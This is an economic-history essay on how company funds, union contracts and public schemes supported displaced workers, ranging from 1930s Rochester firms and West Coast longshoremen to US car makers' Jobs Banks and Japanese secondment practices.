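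The plan covered people who earned less than 50 dollars a week and had at least a year's service. If a firm laid them off because business was poor, they would receive half their average weekly pay, up to 18.75 dollars. Payments began after two weeks and lasted 6 to 13 weeks, depending on length of service. To qualify, workers had to register with a new public employment office and look for work. The employer funded the plan by contributing up to 2 percent of payroll, though in an emergency it could collect another 1 percent from the workers who remained.

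The firms wrote similar rules, but each kept its own fund. They gave themselves two years to build up reserves, so workers laid off before January 1933 could not claim benefits. Kodak had scheduled layoffs for 1 January, two days before coverage began, and Holl does not report how many of those workers received payments.

Even a full fund could have paid the full benefit to only 32 percent of the workforce, and only once. The benefit, thirteen weeks at half pay, came to an eighth of a year's wages, and two years of contributions at 2 percent came to 4 percent of a year's payroll (0.04 / 0.125 = 32 percent). Such a fund would have been plenty in an ordinary recession, but not at GE or GM, which cut half their jobs. Nothing would have been left for a second wave of layoffs.

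The six smallest companies gave up the plan before reaching that stage. Folsom said that they "simply couldn't stand the gaff" in 1932 and 1933. The eight largest built up their reserves and paid every claim. Kodak paid out about 21,000 dollars in 1933, 5,000 in 1934 and 150 in 1935. The total, 26,150 dollars from a fund of 400,000, was less than the fund earned in interest. It would have paid the maximum benefit for long-serving staff, 243.75 dollars, to 107 people.

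Folsom was pleased that the payouts were so low, because he wanted the plan mainly to discourage layoffs. Head office told plant managers that large benefit payments would reflect badly on them, which gave them a reason to plan production more carefully, much as experience rating does in a public scheme. According to Folsom, managers began to consult the company's statisticians far more often, and by 1935–36 several plants that used to lay off many workers had almost stopped doing so. This evidence is weak, because business was improving by then and Folsom was judging his own plan. The incentive also worked only where managers had some choice, as they did at Kodak, which could smooth out its production. It couldn't help a small firm with no orders.

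Other cities didn't copy the plan. Holl counted 29 American companies with unemployment insurance in 1931, including the Rochester group, with 176,000 workers in all. The federal Committee on Economic Security's *Social Security In America* later put the number of workers at about 88,000, two-thirds of them in a single company. Union plans covered fewer than 100,000 more. The two counts may not have included the same plans, but both are tiny for a country where unemployment had reached 25 percent by 1933.

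### From company funds to public insurance

Public insurance had few powerful American supporters before the Depression. Most employers disliked it, and so did the country's main union federation, the American Federation of Labor. Its leader, Samuel Gompers, thought government benefits would make workers less free, and its 1921 convention rejected unemployment insurance. No state had an unemployment insurance law until Wisconsin passed one in January 1932.

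Folsom changed his position gradually. In 1931 he told a Senate committee that a government system was "absolutely impractical", because politicians would control it. A little later he suggested that the government should require every employer with more than ten workers to set up its own plan. That would have dealt with employers who refused to set one up, but not with those who couldn't afford to. In September 1934 he told a Rochester audience that "private relief failed". He then joined the council advising the federal government on what became the Social Security Act of 1935, and worked to get the bill through Congress.

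Holl describes Folsom as a practical man who learned from experience. Jacoby argues that Folsom accepted public insurance in 1933 mainly because he thought it was coming anyway. In Jacoby's account, he entered politics to keep the programs small, and spent most of the next 15 years trying to limit coverage and benefits. Both accounts could be true, since someone who had watched six of his 14 companies drop out might well have concluded that employers needed a public scheme and still have wanted a cheap one. Folsom began his testimony at the 1935 House hearings, recorded in *Economic Security Act*, by reminding members that 400 industrial companies already had pension plans.

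Business as a whole did not agree with Folsom. Leaders of GE and Standard Oil of New Jersey supported the act, according to the sociologist G. William Domhoff, while the National Association of Manufacturers and the US Chamber of Commerce campaigned against it. Jacoby says that even other Kodak managers were skeptical of Folsom's views.

The Committee on Economic Security, which drew up the federal proposals, argued for a single large fund. If each firm or industry kept its own reserve, some would have unused money while others ran out, so all of them would need higher contributions to be equally safe. In Rochester, for example, Kodak's fund had almost $374,000 that it never needed, while six neighboring firms couldn't afford a fund at all. Britain and Germany had both allowed some separation between industries or regions in their national schemes, but had to abandon it when unemployment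 stayed high.

By the end of 1935 nine states and the District of Columbia had passed unemployment insurance laws covering almost 7 million workers, 3 million of them in New York. GE closed its unemployment plan. Kodak and the other Rochester firms gave up theirs by 1938, when New York's system was operating. The state paid about the same benefits for about the same number of weeks, but it covered far more people, and they had a legal right to the money. Company benefits grew again after the Second World War, increasingly through union contracts. Some of these contracts set up new funds for workers who lost their jobs.

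Even Europe's bigger funds could not support workers through the whole Depression. Millions used up their benefits, and national governments had to pay for relief out of general revenue. The committee therefore described unemployment insurance as a first line of defense that could replace part of a regular worker's wages for a limited time. It recommended government-provided jobs for people still out of work when their benefits ended.

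## Union-negotiated funds in US docks, meatpacking and car plants

After the Second World War, American unions were strong enough to write support for displaced workers into contracts that courts would enforce, so employers could no longer treat the benefits as gifts, as they had in the 1930s. But the money still came from one company or industry, so it could run short. How long it lasted depended largely on the state of the business. Cargo was growing on the West Coast docks when employers set up their fund, while the meatpacker Armour was closing plants. The car makers were rich but went through deep slumps, and later permanently lost much of their market.

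### The longshoremen's work rules

In the 1950s longshoremen still moved most cargo by hand, in sacks, boxes and barrels. On the West Coast they belonged to the International Longshoremen's and Warehousemen's Union (ILWU), led by Harry Bridges. Most had no regular employer. Stan Weir's *Effects of automation in the lives of longshoremen* describes how companies ordered men from a hiring hall in each port, where dispatchers elected by the union's members shared out the jobs evenly. Any protection against automation therefore had to cover the whole industry.

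The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Pacific Longshore Industry, 1934-65* (1966) describes the work rules the union had won. For many goods, a sling could carry no more than 2,100 pounds. Employers customarily assigned eight men to each hatch, and four rested while the other four worked. If cargo arrived on a pallet, longshoremen had to unload it on the dock and stack it on another pallet before hoisting it aboard.

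These rules protected jobs, but they also made shipping expensive. According to Keesling's *An Analysis of the West Coast Longshoring Productivity Trends* (1979), union leaders saw trucks and railroads taking coastal cargo, and in 1957 they informally decided to let employers buy out the rules. Bridges wanted the price to rise with the employers' savings, an arrangement he called "a share of the machine". In 1959 the employers' organization, the Pacific Maritime Association, paid a first $1.5 million into a fund while the two sides looked for a way to measure those savings.

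The employers abandoned the measurement the next year. *Moving Goods, Moving America* (Halvorsen, 2021) gives several reasons. Some shipping executives thought productivity gains were none of the union's business, and some firms didn't want to publish their labor costs. The clerks who would have recorded the data were union members. The union accepted a fixed sum, partly because its leaders thought a complicated formula would be hard to explain to members. The employers continued to measure productivity privately for three years.

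Some members opposed giving up the rules for any amount of money. In the summer of 1960, gangs at San Pedro, in the port of Los Angeles, refused to work a container ship with the crew size accepted in San Francisco. The employers' response shut the port for fourteen days, and the union's leaders then settled largely on the employers' terms.

### What the employers paid

The Pacific Maritime Association and the longshoremen's union signed the *Memorandum of Agreement on Mechanization and Modernization* on October 18, 1960. It let employers introduce machinery, stop the double handling of pallets and cut the minimum crew in the hold to four. In return, employers agreed not to lay off fully registered longshoremen because of automation and to pay $5 million a year for five and a half years. Including $1.5 million from 1959, the payments came to $29 million.

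Much of the money went to encouraging older men to retire. A man with 25 years' service who retired at 65 received $7,920 on top of his pension. He could instead retire at 62 and take the same sum as $220 a month for three years. If too few men left, the union and the employers could jointly require men to retire at 62, with an extra $100 a month.

The trustees reserved at least $11 million for a wage guarantee. If new methods cut the average hours of a port's registered men below 140 in four weeks, or 35 a week, the fund would pay each eligible man $2.857 for each missing hour, before deductions for other income. At an average of 120 hours in four weeks, each would receive about $57. The guarantee did not apply when hours fell because trade was poor, which the trustees judged by comparing each port's tonnage with its level in 1959 and 1960. The employers had committed only a fixed sum, so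 if the fund ran short, the trustees would cut everyone's benefits in proportion.

That sum was about 5 percent of the employers' longshore labor costs in 1960, which Keesling puts at $98 million a year. He estimates that higher productivity saved them nearly $4.1 billion in labor costs by 1977. He works out how many hours each year's cargo would have taken at 1960 productivity, then multiplies the hours saved by that year's hourly cost. For 1961 to 1965 alone, the savings come to about $97 million, while the employers paid $25 million into the fund. The calculation leaves out what they spent on machinery and credits the agreement with gains that might have come anyway, though productivity had been flat before the agreement. The association's president told the union that its members had handled 23 million tons in both 1955 and 1958, with slightly more hours in the later year. A true share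 of the savings would probably have paid the longshoremen much more than the fixed sum.

### How far growing cargo paid for it

Keesling's figures show why the protection cost the employers so little at first. His tonnage figure counts all general cargo but only a fifth of dry bulk cargo, such as grain, which takes far less labor to handle.

| Year | Cargo (million tons) | Hours worked (millions) | Tons per hour | Labor cost per ton |
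|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 19.9 | 23.8 | 0.84 | $4.94 |
| 1966 | 31.2 | 26.7 | 1.17 | $5.02 |
| 1970 | 39.5 | 19.7 | 2.01 | $3.46 |
| 1977 | 56.5 | 12.0 | 4.70 | $3.31 |

From 1960 to 1966 output per hour rose by 40 percent, but cargo rose by 57 percent, so total hours worked rose by 12 percent. If cargo had stayed level, hours would have fallen by 29 percent.

Without that growth, the wage guarantee would have been short of money. At 1966 productivity, handling the 1960 cargo would have taken only 17 million hours, 6.8 million fewer than it actually took. Paying for all the lost hours at $2.857 each would have cost about $19 million a year, and the trustees were setting aside $2 million. Retirements would have absorbed some of the loss, and some would have fallen on men not covered by the guarantee. But even a fifth of the cost would have been almost twice what the trustees set aside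 each year.

The local history site FoundSF's *Mechanization on the Waterfront* credits the boom largely to the Vietnam War. The war can explain only part of it, because cargo had already risen from 18.8 million tons in 1961 to 23.4 million in 1964, before the large American build-up. The trade publication Air Freight News points to growing trade with Asia and argues that West Coast ports gained from accepting machinery while East Coast unions resisted it. If so, the agreement helped create the growth that made it affordable. Ships may have spent less time in port, which would have attracted trade. Cheaper labor can't have been the attraction in the early years, because wages rose as fast as productivity and the cost of handling a ton hardly changed.

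By 1966 the wage guarantee had hardly been needed. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Wage Chronology* (1977) records that the union had the unused money paid out that December, at about $1,223 each to 8,726 longshoremen. The total was $10.7 million, nearly all of the $11 million reserve. The new five-year contract dropped the wage guarantee and raised the retirement payment to $13,000, with a penalty of $83.33 for each month a man stayed on after qualifying.

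The timing was bad for the longshoremen because employers introduced containers on a large scale in the following years. Output per hour quadrupled between 1966 and 1977. Cargo grew by another 81 percent, which would have been more than enough to maintain hours in the early 1960s, but hours worked fell by more than half.

The contracts protected the registered men from layoffs. The number of ILWU longshoremen, clerks and foremen on the coast fell from 16,428 in 1958 to 11,401 in 1975, or about 2 percent a year. Early retirement and strict limits on hiring could produce a decline that slow. But by 1975 hours were 49 percent below their 1960 level, so each remaining man had less work.

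### The men outside the fund

Many of the men who worked on the docks had no claim on the fund. In the late 1950s the union and the employers had created a class of partly registered longshoremen, known as B men, who worked regularly and paid dues but could not vote in the union. They chose jobs after the fully registered A men, so they did most of the heavy work deep in the holds. Casual workers, hired by the day, took the remaining jobs and received no regular benefits.

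During the 1959 negotiations the two sides froze the promotion of B men to full registration, because nobody knew how much work would remain. Halvorsen points out that this shifted the risk onto black longshoremen, who made up a large share of the B men. According to Weir (1967), in *B Men and Automation*, the men eligible for the retirement payments moved little more than half the cargo whose tonnage financed those payments. B men, casuals and younger members who had joined the union too late to qualify moved the rest.

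Weir had a personal stake in the dispute as one of 82 B men who lost their jobs in 1963. He writes that the union and the employers tried the men in secret without revealing the charges, and that more than 80 percent of them were black. Their legal fight lasted seventeen years, according to a historian at the University of California, Santa Barbara.

He also argues that few men ever collected the payment, since West Coast longshoremen died on average between 58 and 60. That average doesn't show how many men reached 62, and by his own account the A men in San Francisco were on average over 55 by 1966, so many must have been close to qualifying. He has more direct evidence on working conditions, citing a union bulletin that reported a 20 percent rise in the accident rate in the first year of the agreement. Even among the A men, about 42 percent voted against renewing the agreement in 1966.

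### The 1971 strike and a new guarantee

When the second contract expired in July 1971, about 15,000 longshore workers went on strike for a total of 134 days. Container cranes had eliminated much of their work, and employers had begun to hire skilled men directly instead of through the hiring hall. Travis Johnston stresses the anger of younger longshoremen, who had never received a share of the gains from mechanization.

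The settlement restored a wage guarantee of 36 hours' pay a week for A men and 18 hours' for B men, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Pacific Longshore Workers* (1974). Unlike the 1960 fund, the plan covered both groups, but the employers limited their contribution to $5.2 million a year. At the $5 hourly wage they had offered, 36 hours' pay was $180 a week, so the money could have supported about 555 men without any work for a full year, or fewer than 4 percent of the strikers. It went further in practice because most men had some work and needed only a top-up.

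The employers had hoped to recover some of this money through a tax of $1 a ton on containers that other workers packed or unpacked near the ports. A federal judge ruled the tax illegal in May 1972. From 1973 the employers put $6 million a year into the plan, spread evenly over the weeks, and reduced payments in any week when claims exceeded the money available. The 1975 contract raised the limit to $28 million over three years.

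The guarantee has lasted for more than fifty years, and the Pacific Maritime Association's *PMA-ILWU Contract* (2025) still lists it among the protections for registered workers who get less work because of technology. It has survived because the employers limited what they would pay and decided jointly with the union how many people could register. Part of the adjustment therefore fell on people who never got a job on the docks.

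### Armour's closed plants

Armour, one of the largest American meatpackers, had no growth to soften the effect of new machinery. Its old city plants were losing business to newer ones, and in 1959 it closed six of them and about 5,000 workers lost their jobs. In that year's contract with its two main unions, Armour agreed to set up an automation fund and pay into it one cent for every hundred pounds of meat it shipped, up to $500,000. A committee of managers, union officials and a neutral chairman ran the fund.

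Armour's fund was far too small to replace wages. If the company had closed another six plants of the same size, the fund would have held $100 for each worker. The committee therefore used the money to study the problem and test remedies, mainly retraining.

The committee's first large test came in 1960, when Armour closed its Oklahoma City plant, which employed about 430 people. The committee offered them testing, counseling and help paying for a course. Only 170 applied, and the testers judged that 60 of them, about one in seven of those who lost their jobs, were likely to benefit from training. Counselors told the other 110 that their best chance was casual manual labor. Few of the 60 found work in the trade they had studied.

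The workers' backgrounds explain part of this. Many were middle-aged and had left school early, and their main skills, such as fast and accurate work with a knife, were of little use outside meatpacking. Black and Mexican American workers also faced employers who would not hire them for better jobs. The recession of 1960–61 left local firms with few vacancies, even for people who had finished a retraining course.

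The committee's experience led the two sides to put more emphasis on transfers. Their 1961 contract gave workers from a closed plant stronger rights to jobs at Armour's other plants, and $65 a week while they waited for one. A transfer came closer to replacing the lost job, since workers could keep a union wage without learning a new trade. But many would have had to move hundreds of miles from their homes and families.

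### Unemployment pay for car workers

By then car workers had a more generous arrangement. Car makers often laid people off for weeks when they changed models or sales fell, then called them back. The United Auto Workers (UAW) wanted a guaranteed annual wage, so that companies would bear the cost of irregular work and have a reason to plan production better. In June 1955 Ford agreed to supplemental unemployment benefits as a compromise, and the other large car makers soon followed.

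Ford paid 5 cents into a trust fund for every hour its employees worked. When a worker lost his job, the fund raised his state unemployment benefit to 65 percent of his normal take-home pay for four weeks and 60 percent for up to 22 more. Steel and rubber companies adopted similar plans the next year. The UAW kept improving the benefit, and from late 1967 long-serving car workers could receive 95 percent of take-home pay, less a few dollars for the costs of going to work, for as long as a year.

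This arrangement worked well for short layoffs. The state paid part of the cost, and the company kept experienced workers ready to return. Senior workers had the most protection, because companies laid off the newest people first and the rules made junior workers use up their benefit rights faster when the fund ran low.

### How a fund runs dry

A company that saves 2 percent of its payroll every year for five years builds a fund worth 10 percent of a year's payroll. If it then lays off a quarter of its workers and pays them 60 percent of their wages, the benefits cost 0.25 × 0.60 = 15 percent of the old payroll a year. The fund lasts 10/15 of a year, or eight months.

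The company can stretch this slightly by continuing to contribute for the workers who remain. Write $c$ for the contribution rate, $n$ for the years of saving, $u$ for the share of workers laid off and $r$ for the share of wages that the fund pays. The fund then lasts, in years,

$$T = \frac{cn}{ru - c(1-u)}.$$

The fund would last almost nine months with a quarter of the workforce laid off, and about two years and five months with a tenth laid off. With only 3 percent laid off, contributions would cover the benefits and the fund would never run out. A fund that has stayed solvent for years can therefore still run out within months if layoffs rise sharply.

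Higher benefits exhaust the fund even sooner. If the fund in the example paid 75 percent of wages instead of 60, it would last about seven months. While workers receive state benefits, the fund pays only the difference between those and the promised amount. When state benefits end, the fund must pay the whole amount or the workers' income drops.

Car sales collapsed after the oil shock of late 1973 and in the recession that followed, and by early 1975 the companies had laid off more than 200,000 workers. Chrysler's fund ran out that spring, and GM's followed in May. Workers who had expected close to their full pay for up to a year had to live on state benefits, which Congress had extended because of the recession. The funds were designed to cover temporary slumps, and they failed in this one, which ended with many workers returning to work when sales recovered. The companies could have saved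 more in the good years, but they and the union had agreed to limit the size of the funds.

### Retraining at Ford's Milpitas plant

By the early 1980s car workers faced a more lasting loss of jobs, from Japanese competition as well as automation. Supplemental benefits could only delay the effects of a plant closure, so Ford and the UAW set up a joint national center for training. One of its best-known projects was at Milpitas, California, where Ford closed an assembly plant in 1983.

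Officials at the center celebrated the results, and about 30 percent of the plant's workers took part in some education or training. *Rethinking Employee Retraining* (2026), published by LAWCHA, the American association of labor historians, contrasts that account with a 1985 follow-up survey. Just over 60 percent of those who answered had found other work, at an average of $2.33 an hour less than they had earned at Ford, or about $4,850 less over a year of 40-hour weeks. The survey shows that many workers remained much worse off, but it can't show whether the training helped, because it reached only a fraction of the workforce and did not compare workers who trained with similar workers who didn't.

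The LAWCHA article attributes the enthusiasm for the program to the politics of the time. Companies and unions were trying to replace conflict with partnership, and a jointly run training center was a good example of that partnership, whatever its effect on employment.

### The Jobs Bank

In 1984 the UAW won something much closer to a guaranteed income from GM, which agreed to spend up to $1 billion over six years on what became known as the Jobs Bank. Ford accepted a similar program. The companies had to keep paying workers with at least a year's service who lost their jobs to new technology, outsourcing or higher productivity. Managers could retrain these workers, use them to replace people on leave, move them to another plant or send them to do community work. Workers with no assignment could spend their shifts in a waiting room on full pay.

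The original program did not cover layoffs caused by falling sales; the supplemental benefits still covered those. The longshoremen and their employers had made the same distinction in 1960. The program gave managers a reason to think twice before eliminating a job, because they would save little if they still had to pay the worker. It also gave them a reason to find him useful work quickly.

That incentive was useful as long as normal departures soon opened vacancies. But the American car makers kept losing market share and closing plants. Later contracts widened the protection, and by 2005 about 12,000 people were in the Jobs Banks of GM, Ford, Chrysler and the parts maker Delphi, which GM had once owned. If each cost $100,000 a year in wages and benefits, the companies were paying $1.2 billion a year for work they didn't need. The old work was very unlikely to return, so each extra month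 a worker spent in the bank was a loss to the company.

GM and Ford shrank their Jobs Banks mainly by paying workers to leave. In 2006 tens of thousands accepted payments to retire early or give up their jobs, and by December 2008 only a few thousand remained in the banks. By then car sales had collapsed again, GM and Chrysler were asking the federal government for loans to avoid bankruptcy, and paying people not to work had become hard to defend in Congress. The UAW offered to suspend the program that month, and the government made ending it a condition of its loans. The companies closed their Jobs Banks in early 2009.

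## Job security and worker transfers in large Japanese firms

American car makers paid surplus workers to wait partly because they had too few other jobs for them. Large Japanese manufacturers also had to shrink from the 1970s onward, but they kept most of their regular staff in work, though often in jobs the workers hadn't chosen. They stopped hiring, moved people between plants and lent thousands of them to other companies. Temporary workers, subcontractors' employees and young people looking for a first job had much less protection.

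### How firms avoid dismissals

Long-term employment in Japan is mostly an unwritten bargain, reinforced by the courts, in which the company avoids layoffs and regular staff avoid quitting. *Employment Adjustments in Japanese Firms During the Current Crisis* (Chuma, 2002) lists four conditions a company had to meet before laying off a group of regular workers for financial reasons. The cuts had to be necessary, and the company had to make every effort to avoid them, choose people by reasonable rules and consult the workforce. If it did not meet them, a court would order it to take the workers back and pay their lost wages.

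Companies therefore try other measures first. They cut overtime, stop replacing people who leave, hire fewer graduates and end temporary contracts. Then they move staff to another site or another firm. In a secondment (*shukko*), workers remain employed by their original firm, typically for three or four years. In a permanent transfer (*tenseki*), they become employees of the other firm. A government survey reported in the Japan Institute of Labour's *Japan Labor Bulletin* (1996) found that 87 percent of firms with at least 1,000 employees had a system for such moves in 1995, compared with 12 percent of firms with 30 to 99. Half the people who moved in 1994 were aged 45 to 59, and most went from large firms to smaller ones.

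Japanese pay systems make these moves easier. Yasuo Dan explains in *Changes in Industrial Structure and Reallocation of Human Resources* (Japan Labor Review, 2015) that pay depends on workers' grade instead of their job, so a new job doesn't automatically change their pay. Personnel departments also know a good deal about each employee and about vacancies at affiliated firms, and can move workers without unemployment in between.

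Early retirement usually comes last, and it isn't always voluntary. Chuma describes a retail chain that let about 1,200 "voluntary retirees" go in 1995. Managers had singled out most of them with "pats on the shoulder".

### Who had this protection

Even among men, a career with one employer was never universal. In 1980, university graduates at firms with more than 1,000 employees were the only group in which over half of the men aged 50 to 54 had spent nearly their whole working lives at one firm. By 1994 the same was true of high-school graduates at firms that size and university graduates at firms with more than 300 employees. After the 1973 oil shock, a fifth of the largest manufacturers and about 30 percent of those with 100 to 999 employees invited staff to retire early or dismissed workers whom managers had selected.

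Kambayashi and Kato (2026), in *Long-term Employment in Japan*, measured job security with a government survey that covers more than a million people. They estimated the share of employees who were still with the same firm ten years later:

$$R = \frac{P(\text{age } x+10,\ \text{tenure } y+10,\ \text{year } z+10)}{P(\text{age } x,\ \text{tenure } y,\ \text{year } z)}$$

Here $P$ is the share of the population who are employees with the given age and length of service in the given year. If 20 percent of an age group had at least five years' service in 2012, and 16 percent had at least fifteen years' service in 2022, the retention rate would be 80 percent. The actual rate for college-educated men aged 30 to 44 who already had five years' service was about 80 percent, and it didn't fall between 1982 and 2022. That period included the two worst single-year drops in output since 1980, nearly 6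 percent in 2009 and over 4 percent in 2020. *Long-Term Employment and Job Security over the Past 25 Years* (Kambayashi and Kato, 2017) found much lower job stability among similar American men.

Many workers, but far from all, have at least five years' service. In 2022, among those aged 40 to 44, 65 percent of college-educated men and 57 percent of less-educated men had that much, compared with 46 percent of college-educated women and 42 percent of less-educated women. The figure for less-educated women was only 22 percent in 1982, so the protected group has grown among women.

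Job security didn't cover many of the people who worked beside regular staff. Subcontractors employ a large share of the workers in Japanese steelworks (Uehara 2006, *Rationalization and the Situation of Workers in the Subcontractors*). In shipbuilding, they employed about 32,000 of the 83,000 workers in the mid-1990s (Nippon Foundation, *Shipbuilding*). When orders collapsed after the oil shocks, shipbuilders first took work back from outside suppliers and cut overtime (Yoneyama 2000, *The Succession of Technical Skill in Japanese Shipbuilding Industry*). Taking work back helped keep their own staff busy but left suppliers with less to do. Similarly, when the retail chain Chuma studied closed a store, it offered regular staff jobs elsewhere but ended the part-timers' contracts. It helped the part-timers look for work but couldn't place them all.

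### Steel after the oil shock

Japanese steel output peaked in 1973, just as oil prices rose. Kimura (2004), in *The Rationalization and Industrial Relations in the Japanese Big Steel*, follows the country's largest steelmaker over the next three decades. Kimura calls the company only "S", but it is evidently Nippon Steel.

| Year | Employees | Crude steel (million tons) |
|---|---|---|
| 1973 | 79,686 | 41.0 |
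| 1980 | 71,669 | 31.7 |
| 1987 | 64,060 | 27.2 |
| 1993 | 50,458 | 25.1 |
| 1996 | 36,769 | 25.7 |
| 2002 | 23,100 | 29.9 |

Between 1973 and 1992 the workforce shrank by about 2 percent a year, slowly enough for attrition to account for much of the decline. At the Kamaishi works in northern Japan, cuts in 1984 left 170 people without a job. Of these, 109 reached retirement age, 30 moved to other sites and about 30 retired early.

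The company needed more than attrition after 1985, when a sharp rise in the yen made exports unprofitable. In 1987 it announced that it would close blast furnaces and cut 19,000 jobs by 1990. It told the unions that it could no longer keep everyone employed in the old way, and they agreed to its request for more secondment. By the early 1990s about 30 percent of its employees were on loan. At one declining works the share reached 62 percent in 1997.

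The host firm paid what it considered the job to be worth, and the steelmaker topped this up to the worker's usual wage and added an allowance. Workers still lost some income, according to Kimura, and many had fewer days off and unfamiliar work. Surveys that Chuma cites suggest that such top-ups were common. In one, 75 percent of firms that sent workers out said they guaranteed the workers' previous salaries.

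These top-ups become expensive if the old job never returns. Suppose a 50-year-old earns 600,000 yen a month and the host pays 400,000. The old employer pays the other 200,000, or 2.4 million yen a year. Three years of top-ups cost 7.2 million yen, which may be worthwhile if the company then needs an experienced worker back. Ten years cost 24 million, more than three years of the worker's full pay, and a one-off payment to leave would probably be cheaper.

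The company had first offered workers jobs within the firm, and later jobs elsewhere while they stayed on its payroll. In 1994, after steel prices had fallen, it began to transfer workers aged 55 and over permanently to other employers. It told the union that it was securing "a place of employment", which no longer meant employment with the steelmaker itself. Its workforce fell by 27 percent from 1993 to 1996, but that figure overstates the loss of work because people who moved permanently dropped out of the company's count even if they still worked nearby.

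### The employment adjustment subsidy

In 1975 the government introduced its own form of short-time work, the employment adjustment subsidy. It usually covered half of wages at large firms and two-thirds at smaller ones, for up to six months. Firms could also use it for training and secondment. Chuma reports that 2.9 million workers benefited in the first year, at a cost of 55.2 billion yen.

The subsidy can't have saved 2.9 million jobs. Adding that many people to the roughly one million unemployed would have nearly quadrupled unemployment. The subsidy came to about 19,000 yen, or 65 dollars, per worker, which would have covered only a few days away from work. Few firms would have dismissed someone to avoid paying for a few days. Chuma also cites an economist who doubted in 1985 that the subsidy had done much, and calls the same kind of calculation for 1998 far too optimistic.

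The subsidy also went increasingly to an industry whose jobs weren't coming back. Steel's share of the money for manufacturing rose from 36 percent in 1994 to 80 percent in 1997, while the steelmaker in Kimura's study was cutting its workforce by around a tenth each year. The money may still have given some workers time to reach retirement or find a place elsewhere. Griffin models the Japanese economy in *Labor Reallocation, Productivity and Output Volatility in Japan* and finds that the subsidy raises and steadies employment at firms but lowers labor productivity, because workers stay where they produce less. These results depend on the model's assumptions. They support the concern that the subsidy delayed moves, but they don't measure how many people would have moved without it.

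### When the company had nowhere to send people

Shipbuilders had a deeper slump than steelmakers. By March 1978 the world's backlog of ship orders was a quarter of its level four years earlier, according to *Shipbuilding industry urged to improve its structure*, from Japan's Ministry of Land, Infrastructure, Transport and Tourism. Suzuki's *Secondment and Transfer Practices at Mitsubishi Heavy Industries* describes how the company could move shipyard workers to its engine and plant divisions, to Mitsubishi Motors and to other companies in the group. Mitsubishi Heavy's male workforce fell by 13 percent from 1973 to 1978 and by another 16 percent over the next five years, according to Chuma's figures.

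Smaller shipbuilders had no such divisions, and in the 1977 fiscal year 23 companies sought court protection to reorganize. A state body bought land and equipment from some that couldn't afford to cut capacity alone, according to Oga's *The Purchase of Shipbuilding Land in Late-1970s Japan*.

Working for a big company didn't always help. IHI, another large engineering firm, stopped building new ships at its yard in Aioi during the 1980s. Former workers over 45 had great difficulty finding jobs, and some earned about half their old pay, according to a research summary in KAKEN, Japan's database of publicly funded research. Some qualified as cooks or landscape gardeners but found few openings. Many ended up working in construction or as security guards.

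In coal mining, the state took on much more of the task of supporting displaced workers. More than 200,000 miners lost their jobs between 1955 and 2002, and the government paid for unemployment benefits, training, housing and moves to other regions. Naoko Shimazaki, writing in the Japan Labor Review, gives much of the credit to former miners who, as counselors, helped displaced colleagues find jobs. The mining companies had to help, but nobody expected them to keep all their workers after the mines closed.

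### Why transfers worked better in the 1970s than in the 1990s

After the oil shock, many other industries were still growing. Chuma compares the late 1970s with the slump after Japan's share and property prices collapsed around 1990.

| Change in millions of people | Late 1970s | 1992–1999 |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturing | −1.2 | −2.2 |
| Agriculture and forestry | −0.7 | −0.7 |
| Services | +1.2 | +2.1 |
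| Wholesale and retail | +1.3 | +0.4 |
| Construction | +0.5 | +0.4 |
| Other industries | +0.6 | about 0 |
| Labor force | +2.2 | +2.1 |
| Extra people without work | about 0.5 | about 2.0 |

Japan's unemployment rate rose only from 1.3 to 2.2 percent between 1973 and 1978, but from 2.1 to 4.7 percent between 1991 and 1999. Even in the 1970s, many of the new jobs were worse than the lost ones. Temporary and day jobs grew faster than regular ones, according to the Ministry of Health, Labour and Welfare's *Changes in the Structure of Labor Supply and Demand*.

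In the 1990s, unlike in earlier recessions, firms of every size also had surplus clerks and administrators, so large firms found it harder to place their office staff at smaller ones. A 1994 survey found that 90 percent of secondees went to affiliated companies, and those companies began to run out of positions. The number of people on secondment rose by half between 1992 and 1997, then fell by a fifth in one year, although unemployment was still rising.

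The large postwar generation was reaching its fifties at the same time, so companies had more senior staff to place and a higher wage bill. In the decade after 1973, six of the large firms Chuma tracked cut their male workforce by more than a fifth within five years, and fourteen did so between 1994 and 2000.

### The graduates whom firms didn't hire

Much of this reduction came from companies hiring fewer people. In 1991 there were 2.86 vacancies for every university graduate who wanted a job, and in 2000 there were 0.99. For high-school graduates, the ratio fell from 3.3 in 1993 to 1.3 in 2000.

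Early careers became less stable. Kambayashi and Kato find that more than 70 percent of college-educated men who were new to their jobs in their early twenties in 1982 stayed for ten years, compared with only about 30 percent of those who were new in 2012. Later groups tended to catch up as they aged. Among college-educated men aged 30 to 34, 60 percent had at least five years' service in 2002, down from 68 percent in 1997. By their early forties, the share was 68 percent for the 2002 group and 67 percent for the 1997 group.

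Length of service doesn't measure pay, though. The economists Yuji Genda, Ayako Kondo and Souichi Ohta found in 2010 that less-educated Japanese men who entered the labor market in a recession earned less for more than a decade, while similar Americans recovered much sooner. Many Japanese employers hired regular staff almost entirely from each year's school leavers, so a young man who missed that chance might not get another. Older workers' job security therefore hurt some younger men, and the older workers' retention rates don't measure that harm.

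### Lending airline staff in the pandemic

The pandemic was a better test of secondment. In October 2020 the airline group ANA said it would lend more than 400 employees to outside firms by the following spring. Cabin crew and ground staff went to electronics shops, supermarkets, call centers and local governments. From February 2021 the government subsidized the wages of seconded workers at both the sending and the receiving firms.

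Far more workers stayed at home on leave supported by the employment adjustment subsidy. The government raised the rates, in some cases to cover all of a worker's leave pay, and by March 2023 it had approved more than 6 trillion yen in payments. That was over 90 times the amount in 1994, the most expensive year of the 1990s. The labor ministry estimated that the payments had kept the unemployment rate about 2.6 percentage points lower between April and October 2020. The estimate is rough because nobody knows how many of these workers would have been dismissed without the subsidy.

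Employers normally finance the subsidy through a payroll levy, but the reserve from that levy ran out within about a year. The government covered the shortfall with tax money and loans from the unemployment insurance fund. That was a reasonable way to pay for a temporary shock, because air travel was likely to recover and other firms needed staff in the meantime.

### Early retirement at profitable companies

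Large Japanese firms now invite early retirement even when they are profitable. The credit research firm Tokyo Shoko Research counted 57 listed companies that did so in 2024, and about 60 percent of them were profitable. In May 2025 Panasonic announced 10,000 job cuts worldwide, half of them in Japan, although it was making money. That September Mitsubishi Electric invited staff aged 53 or over to leave while forecasting a record profit. Neither company presented its cuts mainly as a response to AI.

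Automation has played a clearer part in banking. In 2017 Mizuho, one of Japan's three largest banking groups, said it would reduce its workforce from about 79,000 to 60,000 by March 2027, partly by automating clerical work. The cut averages about 3 percent a year, which attrition could mostly cover. If software could replace those jobs in two years, Mizuho would have to find other jobs for most of the 19,000 people or pay them to leave.

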